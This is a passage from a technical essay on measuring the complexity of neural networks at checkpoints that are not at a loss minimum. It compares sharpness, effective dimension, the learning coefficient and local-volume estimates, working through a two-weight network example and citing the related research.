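where g is the gradient and H is the Hessian. At a minimum, g is zero and only the curvature term remains. Elsewhere the gradient term shrinks in proportion to the length of u and the curvature term in proportion to its square, so the gradient dominates at small radii.

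Where the loss surface slopes, worst-case sharpness mostly measures how steep it is. At (0.5, 0.5) with ρ = 0.1, the gradient adds 0.053 to the worst-case rise, and the curvature subtracts 0.001. The finished network's largest curvature is more than twice the value at this point, but its worst-case sharpness is only a fifth as large.

Negative eigenvalues also don't measure the width of a valley, since the loss curves downward in those directions. The largest eigenvalue doesn't reflect these directions, and in the trace they offset the positive eigenvalues. At the saddle point a = b = 0, the eigenvalues are 1 and −1, so the trace is 0, the same as for a perfectly flat loss.

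Where the gradient is nonzero, even the signs of the Hessian's eigenvalues can depend on the coordinates. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) show in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that a smooth change of coordinates adds a term to the Hessian that is proportional to the gradient. This term vanishes at a minimum, so new coordinates can change the sizes of the eigenvalues there but not their signs. If we use the logarithms of the weights as coordinates for the two-weight network, the eigenvalues at (0.5, 0.5) change from 0.75 and −0.25 to 0 and −0.25. At (1, 1) they are 2 and 0 in both coordinate systems.

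Average sharpness is still meaningful on a slope, because Gaussian noise is as likely to move the weights uphill as downhill and the gradient term averages to zero. For the two-weight network, the average rise in loss is exactly s²(a² + b²)/2 + s⁴/2, wherever training stopped. Adding the noise also gives a randomized network of the kind that PAC-Bayes bounds cover. Its training loss is the original network's loss plus the average rise, so average sharpness is part of a valid bound at any checkpoint. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) derives a similar bound from worst-case sharpness, but that bound is never tighter.

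### The rescaling objection

The two versions of 0.25x have traces of 0.5 and 25, so their average sharpness differs by a factor of about 50. Dinh and colleagues made this objection for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number does not change the function such a network computes.

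"Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets" (Dinh et al., 2017) proved that every minimum with a non-zero Hessian has an equivalent minimum whose largest eigenvalue exceeds any number we choose. In deeper networks, rescaling can make all the non-zero eigenvalues large except for at most as many as there are weights in the smallest layer. Measuring flatness by the volume of the connected region with similar loss also fails, because this volume is infinite at every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, which makes all the minima equally flat.

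Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, note that rescaling can make a flat solution arbitrarily sharp but cannot make a sharp one arbitrarily flat, because the largest eigenvalue is lowest when the layers have equal weights. In the two-weight network, the trace a² + b² is at least 2|ab|, which is 0.5 for the function 0.25x and 2 for the function x. The trace at the flattest equivalent weights therefore depends only on the function, and it is defined even when the weights are not at a minimum of the loss. In a deep network, many changes besides rescaling can leave the function the same, so the flattest equivalent weights are hard to find.

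*Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (Maddox, Benton and Wilson, 2020) counts directions by their curvature and compares only models with the same parametrization. This restriction does not resolve the objection, because (0.5, 0.5) and (5, 0.05) are parameter settings of the same model.

### Measures that survive rescaling

Adaptive sharpness scales the change in each weight to that weight's size, so a weight of 5 may move 100 times as far as a weight of 0.05. Relative flatness, from Petzka and colleagues, multiplies the curvature in the last layer by the products of that layer's weights. The Fisher–Rao norm measures the length of the weight vector w with the Fisher matrix G, and its square is wᵀGw. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) proposes the trace of G⁻¹H, which measures the curvature of the loss, H,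 relative to the Fisher matrix.

| Measure | (0.5, 0.5) | (5, 0.05) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, worst case within 10% | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.011 |
| Adaptive, average under 10% noise | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.010 |
| Relative flatness | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 1 |
| Fisher–Rao norm, squared | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Ahmed and colleagues' estimator, damping 0.01 | 1.92 | 1.20 | 1.98 |

The stopped network looks more than twice as sharp as the finished one under worst-case adaptive sharpness, which still includes the gradient, but 16 times flatter under the average version, which removes it. Adaptive scaling deals with the rescaling objection, but averaging is also needed when the network is not at a minimum.

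In this example, relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm both depend only on the product ab, and both rank 0.25x as simpler than x. Relative flatness uses only the last layer's Hessian. Squared error and cross-entropy never curve downward in that layer's weights, so relative flatness cannot be negative. The Fisher–Rao norm cannot be negative either, because it is based on the Fisher matrix. Both measures are therefore well defined at any checkpoint.

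The measure from Ahmed and colleagues does have to be evaluated at a minimum. Their proof that it doesn't depend on the coordinates assumes that the gradient is zero, which removes the gradient term. They also assume that the Fisher matrix is invertible, which it never is in the two-weight network. When the matrix is invertible and the network reproduces the data source exactly, G and H are equal for the population loss, so the measure equals the number of weights.

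Their practical estimator divides each diagonal entry of the Hessian by the sum of the matching entry of the Fisher matrix and a small damping constant. In the example these entries are equal everywhere, so without damping the estimator would return 2 at every point with non-zero weights. The differences in the table come entirely from the damping. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator is only approximately invariant.

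### What low curvature proves about the function

Some theorems connect sharpness directly to the function a network computes. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, study networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, trained on squared error. For inputs of length at most R, they prove that

V(f) ≤ λ/2 − ½ + (R + 1)·√(2L),

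where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and L is the training loss. V(f) measures how irregular the function is. It adds up the sizes of the hidden units' weights, but gives little weight to a unit that responds to few training examples.

The theorem holds at any weights where the loss has second derivatives, not only at the minima mentioned in the title. Stopping early weakens the result only by leaving the loss higher. In the running example, the loss (half the squared error) is 0.78 when training stops early and 0.5 if it runs to the end. With R = 1, the last term is therefore 2.5 and 2.0, respectively.

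A similar inequality for the two-weight network is easy to check:

|ab| ≤ (λ + |ab − 1|)/2,

where |ab − 1| is the square root of twice the excess loss. At (1, 1) both sides are 1. At (0.5, 0.5) the right-hand side is 0.75 and the true slope is 0.25, while at (5, 0.05) the right-hand side is 12.9. Low sharpness together with a low loss therefore guarantees a gentle slope, but high sharpness shows nothing about the function.

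The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of inputs d grows. Liang and colleagues bound the generalization gap at a rate of about n^(−1/(2d+2)) for inputs spread evenly over a ball. With ten inputs, halving this bound takes about 4 million times as much data. They also prove that no analysis could give a rate better than n^(−2/(d+1)), so some of this slowdown is unavoidable. In high dimensions, a hidden unit may respond to only a few examples, which lets it have large weights without adding much curvature. They saw this when they trained 2,048 hidden units on 512 noisy examples with ten inputs. With a large step size, each unit responded to at most 10% of the data, and the mean squared error was 1.105, compared with 0.055 for a network trained with a small step size and a penalty on large weights.

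Flatness also depends on the choice of loss. Logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, has a curvature of p(1 − p) with respect to the network's output, where p is the predicted probability of one class. The curvature is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and approaches zero as the network becomes certain. Qiao and Wang use this to construct arbitrarily flat networks that fit any labels, including random ones.

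They also prove a bound for networks that are still undecided on some examples, and it does not require the network to be at a minimum. Early in training, more examples are undecided, which tightens the bound, but the training loss is also higher, which loosens it. Flatness under this loss is therefore least informative for the fully trained, confident classifiers on which researchers usually measure it.

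### Evidence from trained networks

Jiang and colleagues compared more than 40 complexity measures on 2,187 image classifiers, one for each combination of three values of seven settings, such as depth, batch size and learning rate. They scored each measure by the share of network pairs whose generalization gaps it ranked in the right order, minus the share it ranked in the wrong order. Worst-case sharpness, with changes to the weights scaled to their size, scored 0.484, so it ordered about 74% of pairs correctly. The average-case version scored 0.365, and the number of parameters scored −0.175.

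Jiang and colleagues stopped training each network when its cross-entropy on the training data reached 0.01 and discarded any that never got there. They report that over 95% of the networks had a training accuracy above 99%, so these networks were not underfit. They chose this stopping rule because, after a fixed number of epochs, some networks had fitted the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone could then predict the generalization gap. The rule makes the comparison fair, but it also removes the differences in fit that early stopping creates.

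The study's sharpness measure would also fail on many underfit networks. It uses the largest weight change that keeps the training error at or below 10%, and a network with a training error of 30% exceeds this limit before any change. We could instead set the limit a fixed amount above each network's own training error, but the study did not test this.

More recent work uses sharpness to describe the learned function rather than to predict the generalization gap. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, trained small networks to separate two rings of points, one inside the other. They moved the rings closer together in ten steps and trained 100 networks at each step. Every network classified all training and test points correctly, so the generalization gap was always zero. Yet the solutions became sharper, by both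 the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness, as the rings moved closer, probably because the networks had to learn a tighter boundary.

The networks that memorized random labels were even sharper, by orders of magnitude when measured by relative flatness, and needed up to 20,000 passes over the data, compared with 300 for the rings. On larger image problems, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained networks from ten matched random starts with and without standard methods for reducing overfitting. These methods often produced networks that were sharper but classified new images better and were better calibrated.

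They interpret this as evidence that the better networks had learned more complex functions, but they had no separate measure of these networks' complexity. The training loss is another possible explanation. Their formula for the Fisher–Rao norm contains the gradient of this loss, which becomes small when a network fits its labels almost perfectly. Methods that reduce overfitting usually leave a higher training loss, which alone could make a network look sharper. Early stopping would have the same effect, so comparing checkpoints requires networks with equal training losses or a measure that does not use the labels.

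Other results weaken the link between flatness and generalization. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, proved that flatness implies generalization for some two-layer networks and data sources, but found that for others, some of the flattest networks generalize badly. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested adaptive sharpness on image and language models, including large pretrained ones. Adaptive sharpness did not correlate well with generalization, but it did correlate with training settings such as the learning rate. In several cases, sharper networks made fewer errors on data from a different source than the training data.

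### How the step size sets the sharpness

The correlation with the learning rate arises because gradient descent can settle only at minima whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is at most 2/η, where η is the step size. In a direction where the loss has curvature λ, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If λ is larger than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so the weights jump across the valley and land further away on the other side.

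We can see this in the two-weight network by continuing its training from (5, 0.05). With infinitely small steps, the weights end near (5, 0.2), where the largest eigenvalue is about 25. With a step size of 0.1, the limit on this eigenvalue is 20, so the weights jump back and forth across the valley for about ten steps and settle near (3.53, 0.28), where the largest eigenvalue is 12.5. Both runs learn the function x, but the larger step size halves the sharpness.

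*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that in real networks, when every step uses the whole training set, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian reaches 2/η, where η is the step size, long before training ends. It then stays close to that value while the loss continues to fall unevenly, so later checkpoints have nearly the same largest eigenvalue however much more the network has learned. The eigenvalue stays near 200 with a step size of 0.01 and near 100 with 0.02.

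The rule is exact only for training on the whole dataset at once. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that with small batches, the average curvature of a batch's loss along that batch's gradient levels off at 2/η, and the largest eigenvalue for the full dataset stays below 2/η. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) adds a correction that depends on the optimizer.

The trace and the average rise in loss under noise have no such fixed limit, though a cap on the largest eigenvalue also restricts them. This cap rises when a schedule shrinks the step size late in training, so sharpness can then increase even if the function hardly changes. Comparing the sharpness of two checkpoints therefore requires knowing the step size, batch size and optimizer at each of them.

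## Effective dimension

Effective dimension estimates how many directions in weight space, meaning individual weights or combinations of them, the data have determined. It differs from the trace of the Hessian, which sums curvatures, so that one very sharp direction can add more to the total than thousands of slightly curved ones.

### Counting the directions that the data fix

For a Hessian with eigenvalues h₁ to h_d, the count is

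N(α) = h₁/(h₁ + α) + … + h_d/(h_d + α),

where α is a positive constant. A direction whose curvature is far above α adds nearly 1, and one whose curvature is far below α adds nearly 0. At (1, 1) the two-weight network has curvatures of 2 and 0, so with α = 0.1 the count is 2/2.1, or 0.95. The network has two weights, but the data fix only their product.

Maddox and colleagues trace effective dimension to work on smoothing splines in 1979 and credit Gull with its first Bayesian use, in image reconstruction, in 1989. In *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992), David MacKay calls N "the number of good parameter measurements" and derives it from a Gaussian approximation to the posterior, centred on its peak. If every weight has a Gaussian prior with precision p (one over its variance), then n examples add a precision of nh along a direction where the average loss has curvature h. The data therefore contribute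 a fraction nh/(nh + p) of the total precision, which equals h/(h + α) with α = p/n.

The constant α therefore sets the strength of the prior relative to the data. It is 0.1 for a prior of width 1 and ten examples, or for a prior of width 0.1 and 1,000 examples. If the prior stays fixed, adding data lowers α, and the count rises towards the number of curved directions. MacKay also showed how to choose the prior from the data by setting its precision to the most probable value, N divided by the sum of the squared weights.

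At a minimum of the training loss, the count also predicts overfitting, because a model fits about one unit of noise for each well-determined weight. In *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, MacKay quotes a formula of Moody's that puts the generalization gap for half the squared error at N/n times the noise variance. For the two-weight network fully trained on 100 examples, the gap is about 0.01. Half of this is the network's average excess population loss of 0.005, and the other half is noise that the network has fitted. MacKay warns that the formula assumes new inputs fall exactly where the training inputs did, which is a poor assumption for very flexible models.

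Maddox and colleagues revived effective dimension in 2020 to explain double descent, in which the test loss falls, rises and then falls again as models get larger. They trained image classifiers of increasing width on CIFAR-100 and computed each one's effective dimension from 100 eigenvalues of its Hessian. Among networks wide enough to reach almost zero training loss, wider ones had lower effective dimension and lower test loss. In a smaller network with 2,181 weights, moving the weights a distance of about 10 along the 500 least curved directions changed none of the predicted labels, while moving them 0.1 along the three most curved directions shifted the decision boundary substantially.

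This is good evidence that the count detects redundant weights in networks that have fitted their data. Wilson adds that the count is not itself a generalization bound, though it can be used in one.

### Negative curvature breaks the count

MacKay describes each term of the sum, λ/(λ + α), as a number between 0 and 1. This is true at a minimum, where no Hessian eigenvalue λ is negative, but it can fail elsewhere. For example, the Hessian of the two-weight network at (0.5, 0.5) has eigenvalues 0.75 and −0.25. With α = 0.1, the positive eigenvalue adds 0.75/0.85 = 0.88 and the negative one adds −0.25/−0.15 = 1.67. The effective dimension is then 2.55, which is more than the number of weights.

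A small change in α can also flip the sign of the count. It is 5.8 at α = 0.2 and −4.3 at α = 0.3, because the denominator of the negative term is zero at α = 0.25.

Leaving out the negative eigenvalue does not rescue the count either. For squared error, the Hessian is a sum of two matrices, which *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) writes out. The Gauss–Newton matrix measures how strongly the outputs respond to the weights. The other matrix multiplies the curvature of each output by the network's remaining error on it. At (0.5, 0.5) they contribute as follows:

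| Direction | Gauss–Newton part | Error part | Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both weights rise together | 0.5 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| One rises as the other falls | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

To first order, the output changes only when both weights rise together, and the curvature in that direction is negative. The 0.88 comes from the other direction. A count that kept only positive eigenvalues would therefore include the redundant direction and miss the one that changes the output.

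The error part also distorts the count where no eigenvalue is negative. At (0.9, 0.9), both eigenvalues are positive and the excess loss is only 0.018 nats, but the count is 1.59, compared with 0.95 at the minimum. In larger networks, the distortion should shrink as the loss falls. *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019) reports that the sum of the negative eigenvalues was proportional to the training loss in a network with 6,220 weights trained on 500 handwritten digits. This fits Maddox and colleagues' observation that the count follows the test loss closely only for networks with almost no training loss.

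Most networks in use are not at a minimum of the loss. Antorán, Janz and colleagues (2022) show in *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* that the Gaussian approximation behind the effective dimension count then badly distorts the estimate of the model evidence, the probability of the data under the model. MacKay's method uses this estimate to set the prior.

They also prove that more training may not bring a network to a local minimum. Many networks contain normalization layers, which make the output independent of the overall scale of some weights. Shrinking those weights lowers the weight-decay penalty without changing the output, and this can continue indefinitely, so the penalized loss has no local minimum.

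Antorán and colleagues replace the network with its linear approximation around the checkpoint. This linear model's loss has a minimum and never has negative curvature. Around (0.5, 0.5), the smallest weights that minimize it are (1.25, 1.25). With plenty of data, MacKay's rule then gives a prior precision of about 0.3, compared with 2 if we insert the stopped weights. The method keeps the stopped network's predictions and uses the new weights only to choose the prior.

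### Counting the directions that change the output

The simplest fix is to use the eigenvalues of the Gauss–Newton matrix in the sum. None of them are negative, so every term lies between 0 and 1 wherever training stopped. For cross-entropy, and for squared error with unit noise, the Gauss–Newton matrix is the same as the Fisher matrix. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) gives two upper bounds on the resulting count: the number of weights, and the number of data points times the number of outputs.

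| Weights (a, b) | Count from the Hessian, α = 0.1 | Count from the Fisher matrix, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2.02 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 2.55 | 0.83 |
| (5, 0.05) | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| (0.9, 0.9) | 1.59 | 0.94 |
| (1, 1) | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The Fisher matrix at (0.5, 0.5) has eigenvalues 0.5 and 0, which give 0.5/0.6 = 0.83.

This number counts the directions in which changing the weights would change the network's behaviour, whether or not the data determined the weights in those directions, so it no longer means what MacKay's did. The count would still be 0.83 if someone had set both weights to 0.5 by hand before collecting any data, and an untrained network with random weights also has a Fisher count. The count describes how tightly n examples would constrain the weights if the posterior peaked at their current values, but the posterior of a half-trained network peaks elsewhere.

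The count still depends on coordinates: the two versions of 0.25x score 0.83 and 1.00. Reducing α to 0.001 brings these scores to 0.998 and 1.000, but it also raises the score at (0.1, 0.1) to 0.95. As α shrinks, the count approaches the rank of the Fisher matrix, which is 1 at every point of the two-weight network except the origin. In that limit, the count describes the model but gives almost no information about where training stopped.

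*Fisher Width* (2026) avoids choosing α by dividing the trace of the Fisher matrix by its largest eigenvalue. This gives exactly 1 for both versions of 0.25x. However, one large eigenvalue can keep the ratio near 1 even when many others are well above zero. For a network with a hundred directions of curvature 1 and one of curvature 1,000, the ratio is 1.1, while the Fisher count at α = 0.1 is 92.

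### Other quantities called a dimension

The Fisher matrix also leads to a dimension for a whole model. In *A scale-dependent notion of effective dimension*, Berezniuk, Figalli and colleagues (2020) treat the model as a space in which distance reflects how different two output distributions are. With n observations, we can't distinguish distributions much closer than 1/√n, so they count the cubes of that size needed to cover the space. The dimension describes how this number grows as the cubes shrink.

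For the two-weight network with both weights between −1 and 1, we can roughly calculate the effective dimension by covering the possible slopes, which run from −1 to 1, with small intervals. With 100 observations, this takes 20 intervals of length 0.1, and log 20/log 10 is 1.30. With 10,000 observations, it takes 200 intervals of length 0.01, and log 200/log 100 is 1.15. The ratio approaches 1 as the number of observations grows.

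The effective dimension is calculated without training, so it does not require convergence, but it has the same value for every network in the model. *Effective dimension of machine learning models* (2021) also uses the Fisher information matrix, which exists for every setting of the weights, so we could restrict the covering of the weight space to a small region around a checkpoint. *A Two-Scale Complexity Measure for Deep Learning Models* (2024) divides the weight space into regions before covering each one. Its measure is a weighted average of the effective dimension and the number of weights, so redundant weights can raise it.

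Chunyuan Li and colleagues proposed the intrinsic dimension in 2018. To measure it, they train a network from the usual random weights but let the weights move only within a randomly chosen subspace. The intrinsic dimension is the dimension of the smallest such subspace in which training reaches a chosen performance. If the two-weight network starts at (0.1, 0.1) and can move only along one random line, about half of all lines lead to a point with ab = 1, so one dimension is often enough and two always are.

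Measuring intrinsic dimension does not require convergence to a minimum, but the training runs inside the subspace must be long enough to reach the target if they can. Otherwise the estimate is too high. If the target is the loss of a half-trained checkpoint, every network of the same architecture with that loss gets the same score, whatever function it computes. The score measures how hard the target is for the architecture, so it gives little information about the function that a particular run learned.

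Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, define a measure by analogy with heat capacity in thermodynamics, which measures how a system's energy responds to temperature. The number of training examples plays the role of inverse temperature. They report that their measure is a tiny fraction of the number of weights for many deep networks and correlates well with the test loss, which shows no double descent when plotted against it. The measure levels off at very small and very large sample sizes, and they use the change between these regimes to judge whether more data or a different architecture would help.

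Learning capacity does not require a minimum in weight space, since it also applies to random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which have no weights to train by gradient descent. But it is based on an analogy with a physical system in equilibrium, which for a neural network means weights drawn from the Gibbs posterior. Weights from a run that stops early may not resemble such a draw. Their loss depends on the number of training steps as well as the number of examples, so changing the sample size could alter the estimate by changing how far training got.

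### Rank and the learning coefficient

For a quadratic loss, Ji and colleagues' formula for the usual estimate of the learning coefficient equals half the curvature count, with α set to the spring strength γ divided by nβ. Urdshals and colleagues' settings correspond to α = 10, which gives a curvature count of 0.17 at (1, 1), so an ideal sampler returns half of that, about 0.08.

*Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth* (2025) gives another way to derive the factor of one half, using the information the data provide about the weights. In a Gaussian model this information is half the sum of log(1 + nh/p), and it grows with log n at a rate of half the effective parameter count. Similarly, the learning coefficient λ is the coefficient of log n in the free-energy expansion.

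The two agree exactly in simple cases. Rao (2026), in *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models*, studies linear regression with d weights when the data can determine only r combinations of them. In this model λ is r/2, which is also half the count when α is close to zero. A standard approximation that counts all d weights overstates the complexity penalty by (d − r)/2 times log n. Adding redundant weights increases this error but leaves λ unchanged.

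In general, the rank r of the Hessian at a minimum only bounds the coefficient:

r/2 ≤ λ ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4.

Bushnaq (2024) proves the upper bound in *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient*. The lower bound was already known. An earlier version had (d − r)/3, which Dmitry Vaintrob improved.

The volume law from the section on the learning coefficient explains both bounds. Near a minimum, the loss rises with the square of the distance in the r curved directions. In the other directions it rises no faster than the fourth power, because a cubic term would take the loss below its minimum on one side. Weights within about √ε of the minimum in the curved directions and ε^(1/4) in the others therefore have an excess loss of order ε or less. The volume of this region is proportional to ε^(r/2 + (d − r)/4), which gives the upper bound. For the lower bound, a smooth change of coordinates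 separates the quadratic part of the loss from the rest. The exponents of the two parts add, and the quadratic part contributes r/2, so the total is at least r/2.

*Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (Kurumadani, 2024) gives an example in which λ lies between the bounds. The model picks one of two coins at random and tosses it twice. Its three parameters are the two biases and the probability of picking the first coin. If both coins are fair, that probability has no effect, so it adds nothing to λ. Shifting both biases in the same direction changes the average number of heads, so the loss rises quadratically, which adds 1/2. Shifting them in opposite directions so that the average stays the same raises the loss only with the fourth power of the shift, which adds 1/4. The total is λ = 3/4. The Hessian has rank 1, so the bounds allow any value from 1/2 to 1, while half the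 curvature count is at most 1/2 and therefore underestimates λ.

The loss w1²·w2⁴, whose learning coefficient is 1/4, shows more clearly what the count misses. At every minimum with w2 = 0, all the second derivatives are zero, so the count is 0 for any α. Yet at w1 = 1, moving w2 from 0 to 0.5 raises the loss by about 0.06. Replacing w2⁴ with w2¹⁰⁰ makes the loss much flatter near w2 = 0 and lowers the learning coefficient to 1/100, but the count is still 0 because the second derivatives there are still zero.

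The bounds are also very wide for large networks. If the Hessian of a model with 6.9 billion weights had rank 1,000 at a minimum, λ could lie anywhere between 500 and about 1.7 billion. The rank is hard to measure too, because a tiny eigenvalue adds as much to the rank as a large one, and in practice someone has to decide which eigenvalues to treat as zero.

The bounds also apply only at a minimum of the loss. At (0.5, 0.5), which is not a minimum, the Hessian has rank 2, so both bounds would equal 1 even though the coefficient is not defined there. Under Ji and colleagues' KL loss, every checkpoint is a minimum, and the Hessian there is the Fisher matrix. This matrix has rank 1 at (0.5, 0.5), so the bounds are 1/2 and 3/4, and the true exponent is 1/2. At the origin, the Fisher matrix is zero, so the Fisher count is 0, but the exponent is again 1/2 because the output changes when both weights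 move away from zero.

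## The volume of weights that behave like the network

Ji and colleagues replaced the loss with the KL divergence from a checkpoint's own predictions, which makes every checkpoint an exact minimum. Comparing outputs with the network's own also gives a complexity measure that works wherever training stopped. We choose a tolerance and define the network's local volume as the probability that weights drawn at random from the prior produce outputs within that tolerance of the network's. A function that needs finely tuned weights has a smaller volume, and takes more bits to specify, than one that many settings of the weights produce.

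### Comparing weights with the network instead of the labels

In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) wanted to count the ways a network's weights can change without changing what the network computes. They argue that the ordinary loss is unsuitable for this because different functions can have the same loss. In the running example, the slopes 0.25 and 1.75 both miss the true slope by 0.75, so both have an excess loss of 0.281, and a region of equal loss contains both functions.

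They therefore define a behavioural loss, the average squared difference between the altered network's outputs and the original's. For language models, they suggest the KL divergence. Like the loss that Ji and colleagues used, both losses have their minimum at the original weights and need no labels.

In the two-weight network, a pair with product p has a KL divergence of (p − 0.25)²/2 from the stopped network. With a tolerance of 0.01 nats, p must be within √0.02 ≈ 0.141 of 0.25. If we draw both weights from a standard normal prior, their product has the density K₀(|p|)/π, where K₀ is a Bessel function that is very large near zero and falls steadily as |p| grows. Integrating this density from 0.109 to 0.391 gives the probability that a random pair is within the tolerance of the stopped network, which computes 0.25x. The same calculation works for the networks at the start and end of the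 run.

| Function | Stage of training | Probability at ε = 0.01 | Bits at ε = 0.01 | Bits at ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01x | start | 0.28 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| 0.25x | stopped early | 0.145 | 2.8 | 6.2 |
| x | finished | 0.038 | 4.7 | 8.0 |

The number of bits increases as the network learns. Because the calculation depends only on the product of the two values, the pairs (0.5, 0.5) and (5, 0.05) have the same volume.

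The numbers depend on the prior. With a normal prior of width 2 instead of 1, the stopped function takes 3.9 bits and the finished one 4.8, so the order stays the same but the difference falls from 1.9 bits to 0.9. The numbers also depend on the choice of inputs, since two networks may agree on one set of inputs and differ on another.

### The level and the exponent

For a small tolerance, the volume around any non-zero slope p is approximately

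V(ε) = 2√(2ε)·K₀(|p|)/π.

The exponent of ε is 1/2 for both 0.25x and x, so it does not distinguish the unfinished network from the finished one. The slope p appears only in the factor K₀(|p|)/π, which is part of the constant c in the volume law. Unlike the volume, the learning coefficient does not include this constant.

Singular learning theory has good reason to discard the constant factor, because a difference in exponents always outweighs it as the tolerance ε goes to zero. But this can require a very small tolerance. Suppose one network has volume 0.001·√ε and another has volume ε. The first counts as simpler because its exponent is smaller, yet the second has the larger volume at every tolerance above one millionth.

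Bushnaq and colleagues keep the exponent but evaluate it at a chosen tolerance instead of taking the limit:

λ(ε) = ε · d log V(ε)/dε.

They call 2λ(ε) the effective parameter count. Their example is a single weight with the loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. At coarse tolerances the w⁴ term dominates and λ(ε) is close to 1/4. At tolerances well below c⁴ the quadratic term dominates and λ(ε) is close to 1/2. For c = 0.1, λ(ε) is 0.26 at a tolerance of 0.01, 0.33 at 0.0002 and 0.50 at 0.000001. The ordinary learning coefficient is the limit of λ(ε) as the tolerance goes to zero. It is 1/2 however small c is, even if the loss barely constrains the weight at every tolerance we might care about.

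*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, an essay on singular learning theory (SLT), makes this point for large networks, arguing that almost any small mismatch between the architecture and the task removes exact singularities. The amount of data needed to reach the limit may then be exponential in the number of weights. One of the essay's examples is writing a matrix as a product of two others. SLT gives a clean answer if some of the matrix's singular values, which measure its strength in different directions, are exactly zero and the rest are well above zero. In trained networks the singular values fall off gradually, roughly as a power law, and treating the small ones as zero gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy.

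Some researchers treat the dependence on tolerance as an error to remove. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* estimates the LLC at several inverse temperatures, fits a straight line to the estimates as a function of 1/log(nβ), and reports the intercept. This is reasonable if the estimates approach a fixed value, but Ji and colleagues looked for a plateau in a language model and found none.

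A tolerance-dependent exponent λ(ε) still gives little information about the learned function in the running example. At ε = 0.01 it is 0.54 for 0.25x and 0.51 for x, so the unfinished network looks slightly more complex. To calculate the volume V(ε), we also need the exponent at every coarser tolerance. When the tolerance is wide enough to admit all the weights, V is 1 and −log₂ V is zero bits. Each halving of the tolerance from there adds about λ(ε) bits to −log₂ V. The two functions differ by 1.9 bits, and almost all of that difference builds up at tolerances above 0.01.

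No theorem determines which tolerance to use. Bushnaq and colleagues call the choice an open problem and suggest basing it on the question being studied. For example, if someone trains several networks on the same task from different random seeds, the tolerance could match the typical difference between them.

### Estimating the volume of a large network

Integrating over millions of weights is infeasible, so Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the volume by sampling. They start at the trained weights and choose a random direction. A binary search then finds how far the weights can move in that direction before the average KL divergence on held-out inputs reaches the tolerance. For n weights, the volume of the region is proportional to the average of rⁿ over all directions, where r is the distance found. The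 method requires only forward passes with altered weights, and far fewer runs than the Langevin sampler for the LLC.

Moving the weights in some directions never changes the output. For example, in a collection of small images of handwritten digits, several pixels are always blank, so the weights attached to them have no effect and r is infinite in those directions. Scherlis and Belrose therefore weight each point by its density under the Gaussian distribution used to initialize the network. The volume is then finite and equals the probability that a new initialization would land in the region.

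The search moves in straight lines from the trained weights, so it covers only a star domain, the set of points these lines can reach without leaving the region. This restriction matters even with two weights. The table compares the probability of all the pairs that behave like the network with the probability of those in the star domain, at a tolerance of 0.01.

| Weights (a, b) | All pairs | Bits | Star domain | Bits |
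|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.145 | 2.8 | 0.069 | 3.9 |
| (5, 0.05) | 0.145 | 2.8 | 0.011 | 6.5 |
| (1, 1) | 0.038 | 4.7 | 0.017 | 5.9 |

The star domain of (0.5, 0.5) excludes the half of the volume in which both weights are negative. It also excludes a little more, where the curve ab = 0.25 bends too far for a straight line from (0.5, 0.5) to stay in the region. The star domain of (5, 0.05) lies mostly where a is large and the prior is small. So by this measure, 0.25x is simpler than x when the weights are (0.5, 0.5) and more complex than x when they are (5, 0.05). The volume of the star domain, unlike the full volume, depends on which weights represent the function.

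A worse problem appears with many weights. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions with a half-width of 1 along 500 axes and 0.01 along the other 500. Its volume equals that of a ball with radius 0.1, the geometric mean of the half-widths. A random direction points partly along every axis, so it typically leaves the ellipsoid about 0.014 from the center because of the narrow axes. Volume scales with the 1,000th power of the radius, so an estimate based on typical directions is too small by about 850 orders of magnitude. The average over all directions is correct in theory, but it depends on extremely rare directions that no practical sample contains.

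*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that the longest radius in the sample dominates the average, so one direction with an unusually long radius can make a small region look large. The method can still be useful when the volumes being compared differ by more than its errors.

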